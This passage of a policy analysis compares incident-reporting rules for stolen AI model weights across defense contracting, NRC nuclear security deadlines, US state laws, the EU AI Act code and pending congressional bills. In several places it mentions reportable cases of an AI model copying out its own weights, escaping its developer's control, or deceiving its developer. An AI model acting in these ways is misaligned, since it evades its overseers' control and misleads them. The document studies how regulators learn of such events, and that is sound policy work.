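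Still, GAO's figures suggest that the power to end a contract does little to make contractors report on time. The official who holds that power has other priorities, and ending a contract is an extreme response to a late report. An AI authority would have weaker threats but a much easier job in one respect, because it would deal with perhaps a dozen developers and its staff could telephone each of them.

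Several frontier developers sell to the Defense Department, but the existing clause would probably not cover a theft of their weights. Most weights are a commercial product that the company developed with its own money for all its customers, not information it produced for a defense contract. Contracts solely for off-the-shelf products do not contain the clause. A model that a developer had trained further on military data might be covered if a law or policy restricted access to it.

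Two Senate bills would close this gap. In June 2026 Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026). It would apply to any company that provides the department with a frontier model. The bill sets no computing threshold, so the Secretary of Defense would decide which models count as frontier models. Companies would have to report theft of or unauthorised access to model weights, a model's own attempts to copy its weights out, and credible evidence that someone has tried to steal them. According to the Office of Senator Gillibrand, they would have 72 hours from discovery to report a security incident such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report a material vulnerability or worrying model behaviour.

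Under that bill, the Secretary would pass each report to the contracting officer and to bodies that could use it for defense, including US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency's AI Security Center. The armed services committees in Congress would learn of each report within seven days. The department would have 180 days to write these requirements into DFARS.

In October Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, put forward a narrower bill, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that the bill keeps the 72-hour and seven-day limits but covers only companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more with the department. These companies would also have to tell the department who has access to their weights and how they protect them. They would have to certify at least every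 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.

The certification may be the strongest part of the bill, because it does not depend on the company noticing a theft. A company that signs a statement about its security four times a year to keep a government contract would presumably risk a False Claims Act case if the statement was false, even if nothing had been stolen. An employee who knew it was false would have a financial reason to report it.

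Other proposals in 2026 relied less on compulsion. An amendment submitted to the House Rules Committee (2026) in June would have the department write voluntary guidance for AI contractors on spies and disloyal staff. *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, from the law firm Wiley, describes a draft programme for military AI incidents. The programme emphasises good-faith reporting without punishment and would give contractors a protected way to disclose problems.

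All of these measures cover only companies that do business with the Defense Department, and that group changes with politics. In 2025 the department announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with four frontier AI companies. It then fell out with one of them, Anthropic, over the company's limits on military use of its models. In May 2026 the department announced agreements with eight technology companies, and Anthropic was not among them. While that dispute lasts, a law written for the Pentagon's suppliers might not cover a theft of weights from one of the leading American developers.

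## Graded deadlines for nuclear security events

The defense clause gives a contractor the same 72 hours to report an old infection on one laptop as to report the loss of missile plans. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors and the plants that make their fuel, has several deadlines, the shortest of which is 15 minutes. The current arrangement dates from the NRC's *Enhanced Weapons, Firearms Background Checks, and Security Event Notifications* (2023), a rule that grouped security events by deadline and added a duty to report attacks that are under way or about to start.

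### From 15 minutes to eight hours

Under 10 CFR 73.1200, a company that holds an NRC licence must telephone the NRC's operations centre by a deadline that depends on the kind of security event. The text in force in August 2026 is in *Security Notifications, Reports, and Recordkeeping* in the eCFR, the federal government's online edition of its regulations.

The operator of a nuclear site has 15 minutes to report once its guards begin to carry out the site's defence plan because of an actual or imminent attack, for example when armed people are cutting through the fence. The same limit applies if the police or other officials warn of an attack expected within 12 hours. The caller only has to give the name of the site, the type of attack, and whether it is imminent, in progress or over. The operator may call the local police for help first.

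The one-hour limit covers theft of nuclear material, serious damage to a reactor, and tampering that interrupts a reactor's normal operation. It applies as soon as there is "reason to believe" that someone has done one of these things, tried to do it or threatened to. A credible letter threatening to steal fuel would have to be reported within an hour, even if nothing was missing.

Plant operators must notify the NRC within four hours if someone enters, or tries to enter, the protected area around a plant without permission. The same deadline applies to a visitor caught at the search point with a gun, a guard's lost weapon, and a newly discovered weakness that could defeat the site's defence plan. It also applies to a police response that is likely to bring questions from the press, presumably so that the NRC learns of it before reporters do.

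The eight-hour limit is mostly for failures in the security programme itself. If an alarm on a stretch of fence stops working, the site's security plan gives the company a limited time to make up for the loss, perhaps by posting a guard. If the guard arrives too late and an intruder could have got in unnoticed, the company has eight hours to report the failure. If the guard arrives in time, the company only has to record the fault in its own log within 24 hours and keep the record for three years. This distinction rewards a quick response and keeps small faults from being reported to the operations centre. The company also logs events such as the loss of more than five rounds of ammunition inside the plant.

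A separate procedure gives the company four hours to assess suspicious activity, such as a stranger asking an employee about the guards or a drone circling the site, and to report it if it still seems suspicious. The company calls the local police first, then the FBI, then the NRC, and finally the nearest air traffic control tower if an aircraft is involved. The NRC comes third, probably because the police and the FBI are better placed to find the person responsible.

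### After the telephone call

The company must follow most of these calls with a written report within 60 days. The report must cover the root cause, any human error, whether the same thing had happened before, whether earlier fixes had failed, and what the company has done since. If important new facts emerge, the company must telephone again and replace the whole report with a corrected one.

Unlike the defense clause, the NRC's rule requires very little information in the first call and sets a separate deadline for the explanation.

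A company can also retract a report by telephoning the operations centre with its reasons if it learns that the event was not reportable or the police find no malicious intent. This makes early reporting less risky, because a mistaken report need not stay on the record as a genuine event.

A 2007 case, from before the current deadlines, shows why early reports are often uncertain. That November, guards at the Palo Verde nuclear plant in Arizona found a pipe bomb in the back of a contract worker's pickup truck at the entrance and locked down the site. The plant declared an "unusual event", the lowest of the NRC's four emergency classes. Police questioned the worker and released him. Under today's rule, the plant would have had 15 minutes to report the event if the guards had thought the bomb was the start of an attack and begun carrying out their defence plan, but probably four hours if they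 had only called the police. The guards would have had to decide how to respond before anyone knew what the bomb was for.

Duty officers staff the operations centre at the NRC's headquarters in Maryland day and night. Depending on the event, they alert the NRC's regional office, its inspectors at the plant and other agencies such as the FBI and the Department of Homeland Security. They can ask the company to keep a telephone line open with a knowledgeable person on it, though in an attack on a plant the company may first deal with the immediate danger. The safety regulations in the eCFR also require a reactor operator that declares an alert or a more serious emergency to start a data feed to the NRC within an hour.

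The rule addresses the risk that a report might leak. In an emergency, a company may use an ordinary telephone line to report Safeguards Information, the NRC's category for unclassified details of how a site protects itself. Classified details require a secure line. If that line is down, the company must report what it can without the classified details, though NRC emergency managers can order it to give them over the open line if the event is serious enough.

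The NRC posts notices of reported events on its website. Most concern safety problems, such as faulty equipment or a lost industrial gauge containing radioactive material. The agency withholds many details of security events because they could help an attacker, so the published notices don't reliably show how often security events happen.

### Cyberattacks and missing material

One count of security reports is public, and it is zero. In 2015 the NRC (2015) created a separate reporting duty for cyberattacks on nuclear power plants, now in 10 CFR 73.77. eCFR's *Cyber security event notifications* sets these limits:

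- One hour after discovery of a cyberattack that harmed safety, security or emergency functions.
- Four hours if an attack could have harmed them, or if the suspected attacker is someone with access to the systems.
- Eight hours after the plant receives information suggesting that someone is gathering intelligence for an attack or planning one.

Plants must record weaknesses in their cybersecurity programme internally within 24 hours. The rule covers near misses and suspected insiders as well as successful attacks. But according to the NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (June 2026), no company had ever made a notification under it. Companies had reported through the general safety and security rules instead. The NRC did not say how many such reports there had been, so the lack of notifications could mean that serious attacks are rare or that companies found the special rule inconvenient.

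The cyber rule's narrow scope probably also contributed. The rule protects a plant's ability to operate safely and defend itself, so an intruder who only copied files from an office computer might never trigger it. In 2017 Russian intelligence officers broke into the business network of the Wolf Creek nuclear plant in Kansas, according to a US indictment unsealed in 2022. That network had no connection to the plant's controls, so the break-in itself apparently fell outside the rule.

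Physical theft is simpler to define. *Reports of loss or theft or attempted theft or unauthorized production* (10 CFR 74.11, eCFR) requires anyone licensed to hold a gram or more of plutonium, uranium-235 or uranium-233 to report any loss, theft or attempted theft within an hour of discovering it. The one-hour limit does not apply to inventory differences, which are gaps between the recorded and measured amounts. A plant that processes uranium as powder or liquid will always have some, because material sticks to pipes and filters and no measurement is exact.

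### The 2026 rewrite

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations, including those on reactor security. The June 2026 proposal is part of that work. Comments closed on 27 July. The NRC's *Rulemaking Activities Planned* (2026) had listed 23 November for the final rule, but Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026) shows that by September the date had slipped to 12 January 2027. Companies would then have 180 days to comply. The 2023 deadlines still apply, although in March 2026 the NRC adapted the rules to plants licensed under its new framework for advanced reactors.

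The proposal would keep the four main deadlines but drop the written report for events that must be reported within 15 minutes or eight hours. The NRC reasons that its own staff would go to the site after an attack and document what happened, and that its inspectors can follow up on an eight-hour event during their next routine visit.

The rules for cyberattacks would change more. The separate cyber deadlines would disappear, and companies would report attacks under the general rules, depending on whether the attack harmed a safety or a security function. An attack that impairs a plant's security functions currently requires a call within one hour and a written report. Under the proposed text, companies would generally have eight hours to call and would not need to file a written report. The cyber rule would also no longer mention attacks that could have caused harm but did not, although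 companies might still have to report some of them as suspicious activity.

The proposal is strict about classified information. Companies that hold it would have to report every actual or suspected loss or compromise within one hour of discovery and send a written follow-up within 48 hours. If they then concluded that nothing had been lost, they would have to explain that in writing too. Theft of classified information is the closest nuclear parallel to weight theft, because both classified information and weights can be copied while the original stays in place.

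The NRC estimates that the whole package, which also loosens rules on guards, fences and drug testing, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists objected in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the changes would leave plants more vulnerable to terrorist attack to save their owners money.

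### How well the nuclear model fits stolen weights

Nuclear material is physical, so someone can weigh it and notice if some is missing, but losses can still go unnoticed for years. In 2000, the owners of the Millstone plant in Connecticut were checking records for a closed reactor and could not account for two spent fuel rods, which had last appeared in the paperwork about 20 years earlier. Investigators concluded that the rods had most likely gone to a low-level waste site by mistake, and the NRC fined the company $288,000. A one-hour reporting deadline does little good when a loss goes undiscovered for that long.

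Stealing model weights leaves the original in place, so a count cannot reveal the theft, and a reporting duty has to depend on indirect signs in the developer's own records.

The NRC requires a call within one hour when a lost shipment of bomb-grade material turns up, the same deadline as for reporting the loss, because officials can then stop searching. Recovering stolen weights is different, because police who seized a server holding them could not be sure that it held the only copy.

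The 15-minute limit also makes most sense where outside help can change the outcome. Police can reach a plant while attackers are still inside, and the NRC can warn other sites. An AI developer that detects its weights being copied out can cut the connection itself, probably faster than it could explain the problem to an official. Once the copy is complete, a delay of a few minutes matters much less, although a report within a few hours might still help investigators find the server that received the file.

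The largest difference is the NRC's power over the companies that report to it. No one may run a commercial reactor without a licence, which the NRC can suspend or revoke. Inspectors also work full-time at each operating plant, where they can read the logs and talk to the guards. A manager tempted not to report an event knows that an inspector may hear about it anyway. AI developers need no licence to train a model, and no government inspector works in their offices. The NRC can propose to drop some written reports because it has people on site, but an AI authority without inspectors would depend on such reports much more.

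Other features of the nuclear rules do not depend on licensing. An AI law could require a short initial call and a full report later, let companies withdraw mistaken reports, and require a log of minor events. It could also cover attempts, which California's definition of a reportable weight theft does not. State AI laws have only one or two deadlines, so lawmakers could grade reporting more finely.

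The scale below illustrates how the nuclear pattern might apply to model weights. No law or bill contains it, and the times are rough judgements.

| Event at the developer | Nuclear counterpart | First notice | Written report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is copying a frontier model's weights, or officials warn of an imminent attempt | Attack under way or expected | 1 hour, after trying to stop it | 60 days |
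| Reason to believe that someone has copied weights, however long ago | Theft of nuclear material | 24 hours | 60 days |
| Someone without permission reached a system that stores weights, with no sign of copying | Intruder in the protected area | 72 hours | 60 days |
| A serious weakness that the developer did not fix or cover in the time its own plan allows | Broken alarm with no guard | 7 days | 60 days |
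| A weakness that the developer fixed or covered in time | Broken alarm with a guard | None | Log entry within 24 hours |

These deadlines are longer than the NRC's because the evidence is harder to interpret. A guard who sees a man climbing a fence knows roughly what is happening, while an analyst who sees a spike in outgoing traffic may need a day to rule out a routine backup. If the facts fit more than one row, the developer would use the shorter deadline and correct the report later. An old theft would have the same deadline as a recent one, since the thief may still be using the model.

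The developer would set its own repair times in its security plan, as a nuclear company does, but the NRC approves nuclear companies' plans and inspects whether they follow them. Without a similar check, a developer could avoid reporting weaknesses by giving itself a year to fix each one.

The log would cost little to keep, and if a theft went unnoticed at first, it could be the most useful part of the scale. Investigators could search it for a weakness that the developer had recorded as minor, and its three years of entries would cover far more time than the 90 days of evidence that defense contractors must keep. But the developer would have to store the log where the thief could not alter it.

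## AI laws and bills that impose a reporting duty

No legislature has given AI developers a scale as finely graded as that one. Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that impose reporting duties. The White House has announced one that has no basis in statute, and members of Congress have written several bills, some of which would create a national duty. The table is current as of 5 December 2026.

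| Instrument | Status | When the duty starts | Companies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force | 1 January 2026 | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 operations) |
| New York, RAISE Act | Enacted, amended March 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers, defined much as in California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | 1 January 2027, under the state's default rule | Frontier developers, defined much as in California |
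| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | 2 August 2025, with enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
| White House SI Force statement | Policy, October 2026 | Immediately | Unclear, but it cites an agreement with the leading developers |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Pending in the House | After the Commerce Department names the companies | Developers that the department designates |
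| FRONTIER Act, July version | Pending in the House | Up to 180 days after enactment | Frontier developers (more than 10^26 operations) |
| FRONTIER Act, November revision | Summary released 19 November | Not enacted | Developers of advanced models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed in July 2026 | Not enacted | AI companies whose models cause an emergency |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Most measures 18 months after enactment | Developers of advanced models |
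| MONITOR Act | Introduced in the Senate | Not enacted | Developers of advanced models |

### The duties already enacted

Since 1 January, California's SB 53 has required every frontier developer, however small, to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish a safety framework, and only they face the law's fines. A well-funded laboratory that has trained a frontier model but sells nothing must therefore report an incident, but it cannot be fined under SB 53 for failing to do so.

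New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The March 2026 amendments brought it close to California's law. Developers will send reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

A law that the Illinois legislature passes before June takes effect on the following 1 January unless its text names another date. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, SB 315 had already passed when a federal draft appeared in early June, so under that default rule its reporting duty starts on the same day as New York's.

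Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires any company that offers a sufficiently powerful general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based, to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. Most of the detail comes from a voluntary code of practice, which lists copying weights out of a company as a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting rules, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must still report incidents, but they have to show in another way that they comply.

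The White House's Super Intelligence Force (SI Force) has so far relied on pressure. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that, since its October statement on disclosure, SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor with access to security records might find an unreported theft, but one hired and paid by the company may have no duty to report it. Hashim and colleagues also describe the administration's current approach as, in effect, approval before release. This gives a developer that wants its next model approved a reason to take the October statement seriously, whether or not it is legally binding.

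### What the bills in Congress would add

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not passed by then will lapse. All the federal proposals will almost certainly have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, which Democrats will control.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), written by Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is the only bill in this section devoted entirely to incident reporting. It would require a developer to report to the Secretary of Commerce within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that a listed event had happened. The list includes theft of weights and attempted thefts that had a credible chance of success. It also includes some model abilities, so a developer would have to report that its model could help someone build a biological weapon even if nobody had tried to use it that way. The Secretary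 could add to the list by regulation.

A developer could file an incomplete first report but, unlike a defense contractor, would have to send more information as it learned it. The bill sets no deadline for this follow-up. The Secretary would have to tell congressional leaders within 48 hours about any report of an imminent or continuing risk of serious harm.

The FRONTIER Act is much broader. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July with four other members, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an earlier draft from the same pair would have allowed 15 days to report an incident. The July bill cut this to 72 hours.

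The text of the bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts companies into three tiers:

- Every frontier developer would report critical safety incidents, including any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, and would publish a report on each new model.
- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also publish a safety framework, register with the government and pay for a yearly audit.
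- A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed outside organisation.

The incident reporting duty is in the lowest tier, so low revenue would not exempt any company. Reports would go confidentially to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would have 180 days from enactment to set up a channel for them. The bill would require as little detail as the state laws do: the date, the reason the event counts as an incident, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more by regulation.

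Any member of the public could use the same channel. The Under Secretary would have to review every developer's report but not the public's, which would include any report from an employee who knew of a concealed theft. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objected in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The public channel only partly meets that objection, because it takes reports of incidents but not of a company's failure to report them.

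On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Obernolte is not a formal sponsor of the revision, though Trahan has said they are still talking. Hashim and colleagues describe the revision as the least prescriptive of three bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. They compare the bills on testing and blocking, not incident reporting, but the other two bills would change how much the government learns without being told by developers.

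The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the only one of the three proposals with a Republican sponsor. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them internally or release them. This is the closest any proposal comes to the NRC's resident inspectors. Evaluators who work on site every day may notice signs of a security incident, such as the security team cancelling its holidays. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect until 18 months after enactment.

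Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval for each model before release, with checks by independent organisations. Under a licensing system, a regulator can refuse a licence to a company that hides an incident. But the requirement applies at release, and a developer's most valuable weights may belong to a model it has not yet submitted for approval.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). To use that power in time, the department would have to learn of the emergency early, and the developer would usually be the first to know.

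### The compute threshold

The state laws and the July FRONTIER bill set their threshold at 10^26 training operations. A data centre with 100,000 chips, each completing a million billion useful operations a second, would reach that total in about 12 days. A developer knows how many operations it will use before training starts, and nobody has to judge how dangerous the model is. Universities and small companies can also easily tell that the law does not apply to them. No publicly known model had reached the threshold when President Biden's 2023 order adopted it.

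Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Suppose, for illustration, that better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of ability each year. A developer could then match a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations today with 10^26 in two years. With slightly fewer operations, the equally able model would not count as a frontier model under the laws.

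The laws apply the threshold to both the developer and the stolen model. A company is a frontier developer if it has ever trained a model above the threshold, so Anthropic could remain one because of a single large model. But the clause on theft covers only "the model weights of a frontier model". If a thief copied a Claude model below the threshold, California's clause would not require a report, even if someone died as a result. A developer that has never trained a model above the threshold would not have to report any incidents.

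The count includes later fine-tuning, and the computation for an original training run carries over to versions built on it, so a developer that keeps improving one base model may eventually exceed the threshold. For a distilled model, which is trained on a larger model's answers, the FRONTIER bill's definition does not mention the computation used to train the larger model. The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature first passed it in 2025, did cover costly models distilled from a frontier model.

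The FRONTIER bill would let the Under Secretary raise the threshold but not lower it. A review at least every two years would decide "whether an increase is warranted". This seems inconsistent with the bill's own criterion, which is that the threshold should cover the models that present catastrophic risk and no others. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the threshold, because more ordinary companies will reach it, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Kaplan's account suggests that algorithms have mattered more. The one-way rule presumably reassures companies that a future official could not extend the law to them without Congress. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

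Outsiders also cannot easily tell which models exceed the computation threshold. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models had typically been too high. The FRONTIER bill would require large developers to register their names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not their models or how much computation each one took. An official who heard a rumour of a theft would therefore not know whether the company had been required to report it.

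Moran's bill would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds", rather than a fixed number, and to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. The Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model could do the things on the reporting list. A very capable model trained with little computation could qualify, as could one that someone other than its developer had made dangerous by fine-tuning.

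This test is better targeted but much easier to delay. No company would have to report until the Secretary had acted, and the Secretary would need to know what an unreleased model can do, which is information the developer holds. The words "or other" would also let the department use computation as the criterion instead. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) cites CIRCIA as a warning because it still lacks a settled definition of a reportable incident. It argues that enforcement depends on defining such terms precisely.

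The EU's test combines the two. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, poses systemic risk, and its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold. The developer may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach, and can raise or lower the threshold. This looks like the soundest of the existing designs, because the threshold applies from the first day and the power to designate catches at least some of the models it misses. Most of the Claude models that Kaplan described are probably above 10^25.

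American lawmakers could make a smaller fix by dropping the second test. The duty could then cover theft of the weights of any model a frontier developer keeps private. That would produce a few reports about obsolete models, which would be a very small burden. It would not help with a company that has never qualified as a frontier developer.

### Overlapping duties and preemption

If an intruder copied the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations from a San Francisco company in February 2027, and nobody had yet been hurt, the company's reporting duties would depend on where it does business. California would not require a report. The company would have to report to the AI Office if it sold the model in Europe, and to the New York and Illinois offices if the theft met their definitions. The White House would expect to be told immediately. If the July FRONTIER bill had become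 law, the company would also have to report to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Under Senator Gillibrand's bills, a company that supplied the Defense Department might have to notify it too.

The company could carry out all of these duties, but it would have to repeat paperwork at a bad moment, and several offices would hold an account of the theft. One short form could serve several of these offices, and two of the texts already take steps toward this. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule that is equivalent to or stricter than California's, and a company can then meet the state requirement by complying with the federal rule. The July FRONTIER bill would let state attorneys general opt in to receive the reports that developers send to the Commerce Department.

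Congress could go further and bar states from imposing their own reporting duties, which is called preemption. A federal law can set a floor, which lets states require more, or a ceiling, which overrides all state requirements, but a White House statement can do neither.

The Trump administration wants a federal standard that state AI laws mostly could not exceed. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and that December the president ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens", while preserving some state authority. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes federal opposition to state frontier AI rules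 to concern that overregulation would discourage development.

Obernolte and Trahan's first attempt, a June 2026 draft called the Great American AI Act, would have preempted state laws on the development of AI models for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's office said it would override a California law on disclosing training data, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. DLA Piper warned in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that it could also override the three state laws on frontier developers. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

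The July bill replaced the three-year ban with a narrower and clearer one. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office says that no state could impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. States could still protect children and regulate how people use AI. The summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kind of statute the clause targets, although the word "new" might seem to exempt laws already in force.

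Supporters of a single national rule have a reasonable case on weight theft in particular. The most likely serious thief is a foreign intelligence service, and a state emergency office can do little about one. A developer also has the same weights to protect in every state. However, the complaint about a patchwork of state laws is weaker for incident reporting than for audits or safety frameworks, because incident reports are short and rare.

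The July bill's trigger was also stricter than California's because it did not require an injury. For stolen weights, replacing SB 53 with that bill would therefore have strengthened the reporting duty, but only if the federal system was working when the state one ended. The Under Secretary would have had 180 days to open the reporting channel, and agencies often miss such deadlines. If the ban on state duties had taken effect first, American developers would for a time have had no legal duty to report incidents to anyone in their own country. Congress could close that gap by adding one sentence that keeps state laws in force until the federal channel opens.

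By December, according to Hashim and colleagues, none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift. If one of them passed, a developer might have to send both a federal and a state report after some incidents. The bills would also drop the bargain that may have drawn Republicans to the July version, a single national rule in return for new duties.

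## Which events must be reported

A developer may have to report an event to several governments, but only to those whose definition of an incident it meets. These definitions differ widely for stolen weights. A theft that requires no report in California could require one within 72 hours under the FRONTIER bill.

### The definitions side by side

| Text | Decisive words about weights | What else has to be true |
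|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | "results in death or bodily injury" | The access, tampering or copying has already hurt someone |
| RAISE Act, 2025 text, since repealed | "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm" | The theft, release or misuse itself provides that evidence |
| FRONTIER bill, July 2026 | "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" | Nothing |
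| Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act | "attempted theft" | The attempt had "a credible prospect" of success |
| EU code of practice | "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" | An unauthorised person, or the model itself, did it |

The three state laws share one definition of a critical safety incident. California's wording, reproduced in *California SB 53* (2025) in the AGORA archive of AI laws, reappears in the amended RAISE Act from the New York State Senate (2026) and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, so a weakness in California's clause is now a weakness in all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model of state regulation as emerging. Besides incidents involving model weights, the definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously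 injured, or more than $1 billion in damage), a loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases of a model deceiving its developer.

New York began with a broader definition of an incident. An early New York State Senate print of the 2025 bill listed the theft or accidental release of weights, unauthorised access to them, and unauthorised use of a model. The event had to show an increased risk of critical harm, meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage, but no harm had to occur. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law. The compromise kept several of New York's own provisions, but not this definition.

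The FRONTIER bill, as the U.S. House of Representatives printed it in July, copies the states' clause on weights without its final words about death and injury. The bill does not mention attempts. A developer has to report once it reasonably believes that an incident "has occurred", so it would not have to report an attempted theft that never reached the weights.

Moran's bill covers attempts, but the clause is poorly drafted. The U.S. House of Representatives text refers to weights that "the developer reasonably assesses had a credible prospect of obtaining", without specifying who had that prospect, though it presumably means the thief. The bill also covers near misses, but only if serious harm was reasonably likely and something unrelated to the developer's own safeguards prevented it, such as a user's lack of bad intent. Similarly, under the nuclear rule on broken alarms, a company that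 covers the gap in time only has to log the fault.

The texts also define weights differently. California's law and the FRONTIER bill define a weight as a single "numerical parameter", so if the developer stops a thief after 1 percent of the file, the thief has still taken weights. Moran's bill counts only enough of the model to reproduce or run it, though the interrupted theft could still be reportable there as an attempt.

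The EU wording is less clear on whether theft by a person counts. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code of practice that deals with incidents, companies promise to report a serious cybersecurity breach if their model's involvement led to it, "including the (self-)exfiltration of model weights". The drafters seem to have had misbehaving models in mind, since a model stolen by a person is involved only as the thing stolen. But the code's glossary expressly includes copying by an "unauthorised actor", which would be pointless if human thieves did not count.

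A company that does not want to report a theft could argue that the AI Act does not require it to. The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as death, serious harm to health or property, or disruption of critical infrastructure, and under the code's glossary the Act's definitions prevail over any competing reading. A theft that has caused none of these harms might therefore fall outside the legal duty, although the companies that signed the code have promised to report it. Meta did not sign and has made no such promise. The Commission's draft guidance on serious incidents did not settle the question because, as the law firm Latham & Watkins noted, it did not address the duty on general-purpose models.

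### Six events under each definition

In the cases below, the developer has signed the EU code, its model is above the computing threshold in the American texts, the Commerce Department has designated the model under Moran's bill, and nobody has been harmed.

1. An employee who can read the weights is the target of an email with a link to a fake login page. The company's filter removes it.
2. An intruder logs in with an engineer's stolen password and views a list of the weight files, but opens none of them.
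3. A terabyte of data leaves the network overnight for an unfamiliar address. The logs do not show what it was.
4. Investigators confirm that someone has copied the complete weights.
5. The weights appear on a public website.
6. Outsiders find a way to use a model that the company has not released. They can ask it questions but cannot reach its weights.

| Event | State laws | 2025 RAISE text | FRONTIER bill | Moran's bill | EU code |
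|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocked phishing email | No | No | No | Probably not | No |
| 2. Stolen login, files listed | No | Unclear | Unclear | Probably | Unclear |
| 3. Unexplained transfer | No | Probably not yet | Once theft is a reasonable belief | Once theft is a reasonable belief | Once theft is reasonably likely |
| 4. Confirmed copy | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 5. Public leak | No | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
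| 6. Use of an unreleased model | No | Possibly | Probably not | Possibly | Unclear |

The stolen login is the hardest case. The FRONTIER bill requires "access" to the weights but does not define it. The intruder never opened the files, but may have had access as soon as the password worked if the term includes the ability to open them. A developer's lawyers would probably argue that access requires actually opening the files. Moran's bill mostly avoids the difficulty, because a thief with a working login to the right system had a credible prospect of success. The EU code's "associated assets" might include a list of files, but that would be a strained reading.

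Whether the company must report the unexplained transfer depends on what it believes, and therefore on how thoroughly it investigates. If the terabyte matches the size of its newest model and no employee can account for the transfer, most investigators would consider it reasonable to believe the model was stolen. A company that closes the ticket without checking the size may never form that belief.

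The duty to report a public leak is less clear if the leaker had permission to hold a copy, as the person who leaked Meta's LLaMA probably did, because only the publication was unauthorised. The FRONTIER bill would probably still apply, since everyone who then downloaded the files would have unauthorised access to them. A company that published its own weights by mistake would have a stronger argument for not reporting it. New York's 2025 text explicitly covered that case by listing "inadvertent release".

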